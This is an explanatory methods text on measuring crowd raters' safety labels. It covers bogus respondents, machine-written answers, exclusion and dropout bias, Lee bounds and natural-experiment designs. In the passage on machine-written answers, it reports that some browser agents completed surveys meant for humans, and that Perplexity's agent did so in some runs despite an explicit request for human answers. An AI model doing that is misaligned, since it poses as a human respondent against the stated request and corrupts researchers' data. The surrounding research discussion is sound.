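People who answer carelessly may also give false demographics, which puts their answers in the wrong group. Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, has studied this in opt-in surveys, which anyone can join for a reward. In February 2022 it asked respondents whether they had a licence to operate a nuclear submarine, and 12% of those who gave their age as under 30 said yes. Pew finds such answers are concentrated among people who claim to be under 30 or Hispanic. They may be choosing those identities to get past screening questions, though Pew says the reasons are hard to establish.

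Even a few bogus respondents can distort the results for a small group. Courthouse News' *Study Finds Online Surveys Vulnerable to Bad Data* reports that Pew put their share at 4% to 7% of opt-in respondents in 2020. In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 raters, 50 are bogus and answer at random, flagging half of all items, and 40 of those 50 claim to be under 30. If 100 of the 950 honest raters are under 30, bogus raters make up 5% of the pool but 29% of its apparent under-30s. If every honest rater flags 20% of items, the younger group appears to flag about 29% and everyone else about 20%.

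*Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents* (Kennedy, Hatley and colleagues, 2020) found that bogus respondents can also move a whole sample's approval ratings by several percentage points.

Careful raters sometimes misstate their demographics too, often to protect their privacy. In Huang and colleagues' survey, 52.0% of workers said that questions about age cause them to answer untruthfully, and 41.5% said the same about gender. A worker may lie to some requesters and not to others, so these figures don't give the share of false answers in any particular dataset. Such lies tend to make real gaps between groups look smaller. If two equally large groups truly flag 20% and 40% of items, and a fifth of each claims to belong to the other, the recorded rates are 24% and 36%.

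Checking identities against an outside record may not solve the problem. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) tested three ways of screening respondents. One of them, matching respondents to voter files, increased the error in the estimates because it removed valid cases. A requester who accepted only raters with a confirmed identity could likewise lose genuine members of the groups under study.

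### Machine-written answers

Raters can report their identity truthfully and still submit answers generated by a language model. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, software flagged 8% of people on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk for this. The platforms clearly differed, but the rates are imprecise because each comes from only about 50 people. The 95% intervals run from about 3% to 19% for Prolific and from 71% to 92% for Mechanical Turk. The data are from July and August 2025, so current rates may be quite different.

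The software flagged people who copied text out of the survey and pasted other text in, who pasted something into every open question, or who admitted using a model. Nobody knows which answers a model wrote. Someone who drafts answers in another program could trigger the flag, while someone who retypes a model's answer would not.

This matters more for safety labels, because raters who ask a model which button to click have nothing to paste. Checking for fast completion would not catch them either, since flagged participants took longer than the others (a median of about ten minutes against six), although that difference could be due to chance.

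Flagged participants answered six of nine multiple-choice opinion questions differently from the rest. For example, they were more comfortable with drones recording them in private spaces. These differences do not establish that a model's opinions replaced the participants' own, because the comparison is almost entirely between platforms: 41 of the 46 flagged participants came from Mechanical Turk, and 145 of the other 153 came from Prolific. Only 67.4% of flagged participants correctly answered a simple comprehension question, compared with 90.9% of the others. Current models answered it correctly, which suggests that some flagged participants used a model for the writing and answered the rest carelessly themselves.

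A label attributed to a "Black woman over 45" may be a chatbot's, which can distort comparisons between identity groups. If the same share of each group copies one model's labels, the measured gap between the groups shrinks by that share. A true gap of 20 points would shrink to 18.4 points if 8% of each group copied, and to 3.3 points if 83.7% did. If one group copies more than the other, a model that labels more or less strictly than the raters can create a gap between groups that agree.

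The copying is hard to prevent. When the researchers disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, 29.4% of participants gave useless answers, such as "yes" to a question that asked for an explanation. On Prolific, the flagged share fell from 8% to zero when participants were asked not to use AI, but that 8% was only four people out of 50, too few to show that the request worked.

Asking for human answers had a clearer effect on browser agents, which fill in a survey by themselves. In tests from February 2026, Claude's agent completed 17 of 30 runs of the ordinary survey and none of 30 when the survey included the request. Perplexity's agent completed 21 runs without the request and 7 with it. Gemini's agent refused every time.

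### Exclusions after random assignment

In an experiment, filtering people out after random assignment can undo the randomization, because the version of the task they received may affect who gets removed.

In this invented example, the wording of the instructions has no effect on how raters label. Half of the raters are patient and flag 40% of items, and half are hasty and flag 20%. An attention check comes at the end. Everyone passes it after the short instructions, but half of the hasty raters fail it after the long ones and are removed. With 100 raters per version, the average is 30% for the short version. The long version is left with 50 patient and 25 hasty raters, whose average is 33.3%. The requester would conclude that longer instructions make people stricter.

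The comparison could be unfair even if the pass rates were equal. If 25 of the patient raters had instead failed the short version out of boredom, both versions would keep 75 people, but their averages would be 26.7% and 33.3%.

This mistake is common even among specialists. *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* (Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, 2018) reviewed 75 experiments from three leading political science journals. In 35 of them (46.7%), the researchers dropped participants or adjusted their results based on something the treatment could have affected.

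They also ran an experiment to show how badly this can distort a result. About 1,200 people on Mechanical Turk read a short biography of a Colorado judge, and a random half also learned that Donald Trump had named the judge as a possible Supreme Court nominee. Learning this lowered support for keeping the judge in office by 0.214 points on a four-point scale. But among people who then placed the judge's politics within one point of their own, it appeared to raise support by 0.257 points.

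The reversal occurs because that subset was selected on perceived closeness, which is a collider. News of the endorsement made the judge seem more conservative, so the people who felt close to the judge after reading it were more conservative than those who felt close without reading it.

Studies that cross rater groups with task versions have a related problem because they have to divide raters by identity. Montgomery and colleagues point out that a treatment can affect even how people report their race or party. For example, a conversation about a rater's background might change which identity they report afterwards. Asking about identity before the treatment avoids this, but Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2025) warn in *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs* that the early questions may change how people respond to the treatment. As with questions about values,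 a separate earlier survey reduces both risks.

### Raters who quit

Raters filter themselves when they drop out. Zhou and Fishbach (2016), in *The pitfall of experimenting on the web*, found that 30% to 50% of participants quit some standard psychology experiments online, and that the rate depended on the version of the experiment.

In one of their demonstrations, which Collins reports in *Thinking About Eyeliner Makes You Weigh Less*, they asked 198 people for their position on gun control, had half of them write an explanation, and then asked again. Nobody quit the group that wrote nothing, but 36% quit the other group, and most of them opposed gun control. This made writing seem to increase support for gun control.

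The demonstration in the title compared people who wrote about eyeliner with people who wrote about aftershave. Those who finished the eyeliner task weighed about 23 pounds less. Collins attributes this to the share of women, which was 43% in the eyeliner group and 30% in the aftershave group. But if men outweigh women by 30 pounds on average, that 13-point difference accounts for only about 4 pounds. The rest must come from chance or from other differences between those who stayed, so balancing the groups by gender would not have fixed the comparison.

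A safety task could have the same problem if one version asks raters to explain every label or shows them more disturbing examples. Zhou and Fishbach halved the dropout by telling people beforehand why quitting causes problems and having them write out a promise to answer open questions. A requester can do this before assigning raters to versions, so that people who dislike writing leave before they unbalance the comparison.

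### Lee bounds

When dropout still differs between versions, a researcher can use Lee bounds, which the economist David Lee published in 2009, to calculate how much it could affect the results. The method assumes that the version affects dropout in only one direction, which here means that anyone who would finish the long version would also finish the short one.

Suppose a requester assigns 100 raters to each version, 90 finish the short one and 72 finish the long one. These are invented figures. The short version then has 18 extra finishers who would have quit the long one. Nobody can tell which 18 they are, so the method considers the two extremes by removing the strictest 18 and then the most lenient 18. The 90 finishers consist of 18 raters at each of five levels, flagging 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of items:

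| Short version | Average, short | Average, long | Effect of the long version |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 90 finishers | 30% | 33% | +3 points |
| Without the strictest 18 | 25% | 33% | +8 points |
| Without the most lenient 18 | 35% | 33% | −2 points |

For raters who would finish either version, the effect is between −2 and +8 points, before allowing for chance variation. Dropout alone could therefore explain the apparent 3-point rise.

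Montgomery and colleagues recommend a more cautious method, the extreme value bounds used above for the lynching conversation. This method fills in the missing labels with the highest and lowest possible values. Here it would put the effect for all 200 raters between about −13 and +25 points. The bounds need no assumption about who quits, but they are often too wide to be useful. A requester can narrow them by paying a random sample of those who quit to come back and finish.

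Both kinds of bounds widen when used to estimate how a new version changes the gap between groups. If the effect is between −2 and +8 points in one group and between +1 and +5 in another, the gap could have changed by up to 7 points in either direction.

Lee bounds work better for comparing versions of a task than for comparing groups of raters. Applying them to the gap between Black and White raters would mean assuming that anyone who stayed in the pool as a White rater would also have stayed as a Black rater. This assumption raises all the earlier difficulties with imagining the same person with a different race.

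### Checks that do not depend on opinion

A fair attention check has an answer that does not depend on what the rater finds harmful. For example, a requester could ask raters to read a recipe and choose its third ingredient. If raters take the check before they are randomly assigned to versions of the task, removing those who fail leaves the randomization intact. The check still affects who takes part, since it may remove more of those who read in a second language. It also won't stop a rater who uses a language model.

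Another test is for the requester to show a few items twice, far apart, and count how often each rater gives the same label. Strict and lenient raters can both be consistent, so this penalises neither. But someone who clicks "safe" every time will pass, and careful people can fail because they sometimes change their minds about borderline items. If careful raters repeat 90% of their labels, requiring at least four matches out of five would remove about 8% of them and let through about 19% of those who answer at random.

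Estimating carelessness from the repeated items is often better than removing raters. In the example of the false 5.4-point gap, if careful raters repeat 90% of their labels and random ones repeat 50%, the first group would repeat 89.2% overall and the second 82%. These rates imply that about 2% of the first group and 20% of the second answer at random. Subtracting the random answers from the second group's rate gives (26 − 0.20 × 50) / 0.80 = 20%, and the same calculation for the first group also gives 20%. The correction assumes that careless raters click at random and that careful raters are equally consistent in both groups.

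Requesters should fix their filtering rule before anyone looks at the labels, and report the label gap with and without the excluded raters. If the two figures are close, the choice of filter hardly matters. If they differ, knowing how many raters were removed from each group, and why each was removed, helps readers judge whether the filter removed careless answers or differences of opinion.

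## Natural experiments and raters observed under two regimes

Platforms often change their guidelines, entry rules or pay without randomising anything. If the change has a date or a cutoff, a researcher can sometimes estimate its effect by comparing labels on either side. Economists call this a natural experiment and have several designs for analysing it. The studies used here to illustrate those designs come from economics. Applying the designs to safety labels is only a proposal, and the figures in the labelling examples are invented unless a study is named.

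### How much labels change without a new rule

A rater's labels change even when the rules stay the same. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) had US raters on Prolific label 50 items for each of four tasks and relabel them two weeks later. The 16 people who finished both rounds repeated 74.2% of their labels overall, and 74.4% when judging whether a text was offensive. Two different raters agreed on 68.3% of the offensiveness labels, so people agreed with their earlier selves only a little more often than with someone else. But these items had divided earlier raters, so labels for ordinary items are probably more stable.

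If a rater gives their usual answer to each item with the same probability in both rounds, repeating 74.4% of labels implies that this probability is about 85%, because 0.85² + 0.15² ≈ 0.745. About 13 of the 50 labels change between rounds. If each change is equally likely to go either way, the rater's share of "offensive" labels typically moves by about 7 percentage points. The average share across 100 such raters typically moves by less than one point.

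Drift, in which labels move in one direction, does not average out if it affects many raters at once. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two raters judged whether examples of antithesis in research papers were annoying. On 80 hidden repeats, one rater gave the same label as before 61 times and the other 67 times. One rater labelled two batches on different days, and called 5.6% of the examples from 2026 papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second. If a new guideline had been introduced between the batches, the increase could have been attributed to it.

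### Comparing two platforms before and after

Difference-in-differences uses a second platform to estimate what would have happened without the new rule. It needs labels from both platforms before and after the change, preferably on random draws from one fixed set of items:

| | Before | After | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform with new guidelines | 30% | 42% | +12 |
| Comparison platform | 31% | 35% | +4 |

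The estimated effect of the guidelines is 12 − 4 = 8 points. A news story that made raters everywhere more alert to harm might explain the other 4 points.

*Life Sequence Transformer* (2025) summarises a famous natural experiment, Card and Krueger's 1994 study of the minimum wage. New Jersey raised its minimum from $4.25 to $5.05 in April 1992. Card and Krueger compared fast-food employment in New Jersey and neighbouring Pennsylvania in February and November of that year.

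The key assumption is parallel trends, meaning that both platforms' averages would have changed by the same amount under the old guidelines. *Using causal diagrams to assess parallel trends in difference-in-differences studies* (2025) also requires that nobody responds to the change in advance, as raters might if they saw a draft. The method estimates the effect on the platform that adopted the new guidelines, which may differ from the effect elsewhere.

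A researcher can check whether the two averages moved together in earlier months. If they did, the assumption is more plausible but not proven, because something else may have happened on one platform in the month of the change. If the first platform's rate would have risen by 12 points anyway, the change caused none of the eight-point difference.

Assuming parallel trends in percentage points is also different from assuming them in odds. If the comparison platform had gone from 5% to 9%, it would still have risen four points, and the estimate would still be +8. But its odds of an "unsafe" label would have grown by a factor of 1.88, and the same growth would have taken the first platform from 30% to 44.6%. Because the observed rate was 42%, the new guidelines would seem to have lowered it. A comparison platform with a similar starting rate mostly avoids this problem.

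The people in each sample may change too. Sant'Anna and Xu (2023), in *Difference-in-Differences with Compositional Changes*, cite a study of the file-sharing service Napster and spending on music. Early internet users were younger, richer and better educated than later ones, so some of the fall in average spending could have come from the change in who was online. Suppose a third of the raters on a labelling platform are strict and flag 50% of items, while the rest flag 20%, giving an average of 30%. If long new guidelines drive away lenient raters until half the pool is strict, the average rises to 35% even though no one labels differently. Selection would then account for five of the eight points.

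Sant'Anna and Xu show how to adjust for such changes using measured characteristics, though this makes the estimates somewhat less precise. They also provide a test that compares the estimates with and without the adjustment. Like weighting, neither the adjustment nor the test deals with selection among people who share the same recorded characteristics.

The same subtraction works for the gap in labels between two groups of raters. If the gap fell from 10 points to 4 on the platform with new guidelines, and from 9 to 8 on the other, the estimated effect on the gap would be −6 − (−1) = −5 points. This estimate assumes parallel trends in the two platforms' gaps rather than in their averages.

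Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2026) warn in *Difference-in-Differences Designs* that researchers' methods can become ad hoc when a study has more than two groups or two periods. If several platforms adopt the guidelines at different times, the safest comparison is with platforms that have not yet adopted them. Platforms whose raters are still adjusting to the guidelines give a poor estimate of what would have happened without them.

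### One platform over time

When there is no comparison platform, an interrupted time series compares the platform with its own past. The researcher fits a trend to many periods before the change, extends it, and compares it with the later results. Suppose the monthly share of unsafe labels was 27%, 28%, 29% and 30% before the change, and 39%, 40%, 41% and 42% after it. The old trend predicts 31% to 34%, so the estimated effect is eight percentage points in each month. A real study would need more than four months of history, but would use the same calculation.

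The design assumes that the trend would have continued without the rule change and that nothing else changed on that date. One check is to pretend the rule changed on other dates and see how often a jump of the same size appears.

Agreement between raters can change sharply without a new rule. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students labelled the sentiment of tweets in Setswana, a southern African language. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. The steepest drop, from 0.82 to 0.64, came between the fourth and fifth batches. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that coursework deadlines made the students spread their work over more days. Agreement was 0.98 on tweets that all three labelled within a minute and 0.65 on those they labelled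 more than a day apart. Working at different times may have lowered agreement, but students working at the same time might also have compared answers.

Practice can also produce a trend. In *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023), agreement within pairs of raters rose from 68.75% to 93% over four rounds with peer feedback. If a platform introduces new guidelines and feedback sessions together, a time series cannot separate their effects.

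### A cutoff on approval rates

Some platforms treat workers differently above and below a cutoff score, which allows a regression discontinuity design. Suppose workers with an approval rate of at least 95% receive detailed guidelines, everyone else receives short ones, and both groups label the same items. The researcher needs each rater's labels and exact approval rate when the platform applied the rule. They then fit a line on each side of the cutoff to show how labels vary with approval rate. If the lines reach 34% from below the cutoff and 39% from above, the estimated effect of the detailed guidelines is five percentage points.

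This assumes that raters just above and just below 95% would label similarly under the same guidelines. The estimate applies only to raters near the cutoff, so it may be of little use for one with a rate of 80%.

An ordinary entry requirement does not work as a natural experiment, because the people it excludes provide no labels to compare. For example, Abercrombie and colleagues admitted only raters with a 100% approval rate.

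The main danger is that workers manage their approval rates. A worker with 47 approvals from 50 tasks (94%) could reach 57 from 60 (95%) by doing ten easy tasks. Workers can also avoid tasks that a requester might reject. Those who do these things may need the income more, or be more inclined to give the answer they think a requester wants.

To check whether people manipulated their scores to reach a cutoff, researchers usually look for an unusually large number of people just above it. Some bunching in approval rates occurs without manipulation, since 19 approvals out of 20 is exactly 95%. Comparing the distribution with the one from before the platform announced the rule would help to distinguish this bunching from manipulation. Without manipulation, raters' age and earlier labels should not jump at the cutoff. A platform can prevent manipulation by applying the rule to scores it recorded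 before the announcement.

### Raters who move

Some firms pay higher wages than others, either because they pay everyone more or because they employ people who would earn more anywhere. The economists John Abowd, Francis Kramarz and David Margolis proposed a way to separate the two explanations in 1999, by following workers who change firms. Bonhomme, Lamadon and Manresa (2026), in *A Users' Guide to Uncovering Worker and Firm Effects*, explain the method, which economists call AKM. For labels, the model would be:

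y(i, p, t) = α(i) + ψ(p) + e(i, p, t)

Here y is the average label that rater i gives to comparable items on platform p in period t. The rater effect α(i) is the same for a person on every platform, the platform effect ψ(p) is the same for everyone on a platform, and e is the remaining variation. Two versions of the guidelines can take the place of two platforms. The data must identify the same person in both settings, which is difficult if each platform uses its own anonymous worker numbers.

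| | Flagged on A | Flagged on B | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone on each platform | 40% | 25% | 15 |
| Raters who moved from A to B | 42% | 36% | 6 |
| Raters who moved from B to A | 30% | 24% | 6 |

The platform effect is six points, and the other nine come from differences between the people on A and B. Strict raters may prefer platform A, but this does not bias the result because the estimate compares each mover with themselves, so the researcher does not need to know why some raters are stricter.

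Bonhomme and colleagues cite US data for 2007–2013 in which 39% of the variance in log annual earnings lay between firms, but firm effects accounted for only 10% of the total variance. Much of the difference between firms came from the workers they employed and from the tendency of higher earners to work at higher-paying firms.

The method needs enough movers. If raters vary as they did in the earlier example of two instruction versions, 50 movers who each label 25 items on each platform would give a standard error of about 1.6 points. Platforms A and B can also be compared through a third platform, C, by subtracting the B–C difference from the A–C difference. If no chain of movers connects two platforms, the model cannot separate the platforms' effects from those of their raters.

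If few raters move between platforms, a comparison of two platforms is imprecise. Estimates of the share of variance due to platforms, made across many platforms, are also biased, because noise in each platform's estimated effect is counted as real variation. In wage data from five countries, correcting this bias reduced the share of wage variance attributed to firms from 12–24% to 5–17%. Bonhomme and colleagues recommend removing movers at random to see whether the result changes. *Mixed-Effects Methods for Search and Matching Research* (2023) describes an alternative that avoids this bias but pulls every estimated effect towards the average.

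Moves must also be unrelated to changes in raters' views. Suppose people leave platform A once they have grown used to abusive text. They would flag fewer items on B even if the platforms were identical, and the model would attribute the fall to B. Plotting movers' labels month by month can reveal this, because their flag rates would start to fall before they left. Moves in opposite directions should also produce equal and opposite changes, as in the table. The re-interview design avoids the problem because the requester randomly chooses whom to invite to the other platform.

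Label differences can be attributed to rater identity only if the differences between raters persist over time. In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), six raters judged some of the same images again after five months. Scores from the same rater correlated at 0.788, compared with 0.673 for scores from different raters.

AKM also assumes that a platform shifts everyone's labels equally. Wage researchers have found that firm effects differ between men and women and between racial groups. In a study of raters, such a difference would be the interaction between group and task, so researchers studying label gaps should estimate the platform effect separately for each group. The basic model also ignores past employers. If raters keep applying A's strict rules after moving to B, the measured platform effect will be too small.

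The platform effect still combines the layout, guidelines, pay and everything else the platform sets. *The AI Training Rate Card*, an analysis by the job board AITraining.jobs, compares pay advertised on 4 December 2026. For roles open to US residents, the best-paying platform typically offered 4.35 times the rate of the worst-paying one for the same kind of work.

*On Crowdsourcing Task Design for Discourse Relation Annotation* (2024) comes close to this design, although its labels concern links between sentences. The researchers invited 199 people who had described these links in their own words to repeat the task by choosing from a fixed list. They all did the free version first, so carry-over and practice could also affect the comparison.

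### When guidelines, pay and staff change together

Recent changes at GlobalLogic, a contractor whose raters evaluate Google's Gemini, would be hard to analyse with any of these designs. Raters had been told to skip prompts that required expertise they lacked, but in December 2024, according to Android Authority, they were told to stop skipping them. This changed both the instructions and who labelled which items. If raters then labelled fewer medical replies "unsafe", the reason could be that people without medical knowledge had started to judge them.

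*The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) reproduces a newspaper report in which a GlobalLogic rater said that guidelines changed too quickly to enforce consistently. The time allowed per task reportedly fell from 30 minutes to as little as 10. More than 200 contract workers reportedly lost their jobs after seeking better pay and conditions (Outlook Business, *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*), and they are unlikely to be a random sample of the pool. A shift in labels over this period could come from the changing guidelines, the shorter deadlines or the loss of these workers.

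Following the raters who stay can at least separate turnover from the rest. Suppose a pool's rate rises from 30% to 42% while half of its raters leave and new people replace them:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Raters who stayed | 31% | 37% |
| Raters who left | 29% | – |
| Raters who joined | – | 47% |
| Whole pool | 30% | 42% |

The raters who stayed rose by six points. If the new conditions had the same effect on those who joined, the newcomers would have flagged 41% under the old ones. Replacing half the pool then accounts for half of 41 − 29, or six points, and the new conditions account for the other six. This split depends on assuming the same effect in both groups, because nobody observed the newcomers under the old conditions. The six points attributed to the new conditions combine the effects of new guidelines, shorter deadlines and any drift.

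In a small team, one new rater can noticeably change agreement. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), exact agreement on whether a text was stigmatising fell from 0.62 to 0.39 in the round that introduced a new rater. Pairwise comparisons showed that the new rater agreed little with the two returning raters. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023) reports replacing one of three raters about halfway through and training the replacement until agreement matched the original team's. Such training prevents a visible change in agreement, but it may do so by teaching the new rater to set aside a different view.

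Dismissals can change a pool of raters even when the guidelines stay the same. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026) describes contractors reportedly fired for using AI tools while reviewing ChatGPT prompts. If some of them had been copying a model's labels, the pool's average label could shift when they left.

When a project is cancelled, its raters may change jobs without having chosen to leave. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) describes a worker at the data company Mercor whose project stopped after two days and who received a different offer about a week later. Losing a project is less likely than quitting to reflect a change in the worker's views. But the worker still chose to accept the next offer, and the work changed from writing prompts and model answers to evaluating conversations, so the two jobs produced no comparable labels.

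Requesters who control a change can make it much easier to study. They can have raters label random draws from a fixed set of items every month, keep pay constant while the guidelines change, and record when each person joins and leaves. They can also delay the new guidelines for a random half of the raters, which turns the natural experiment into a randomised one while the delay lasts.
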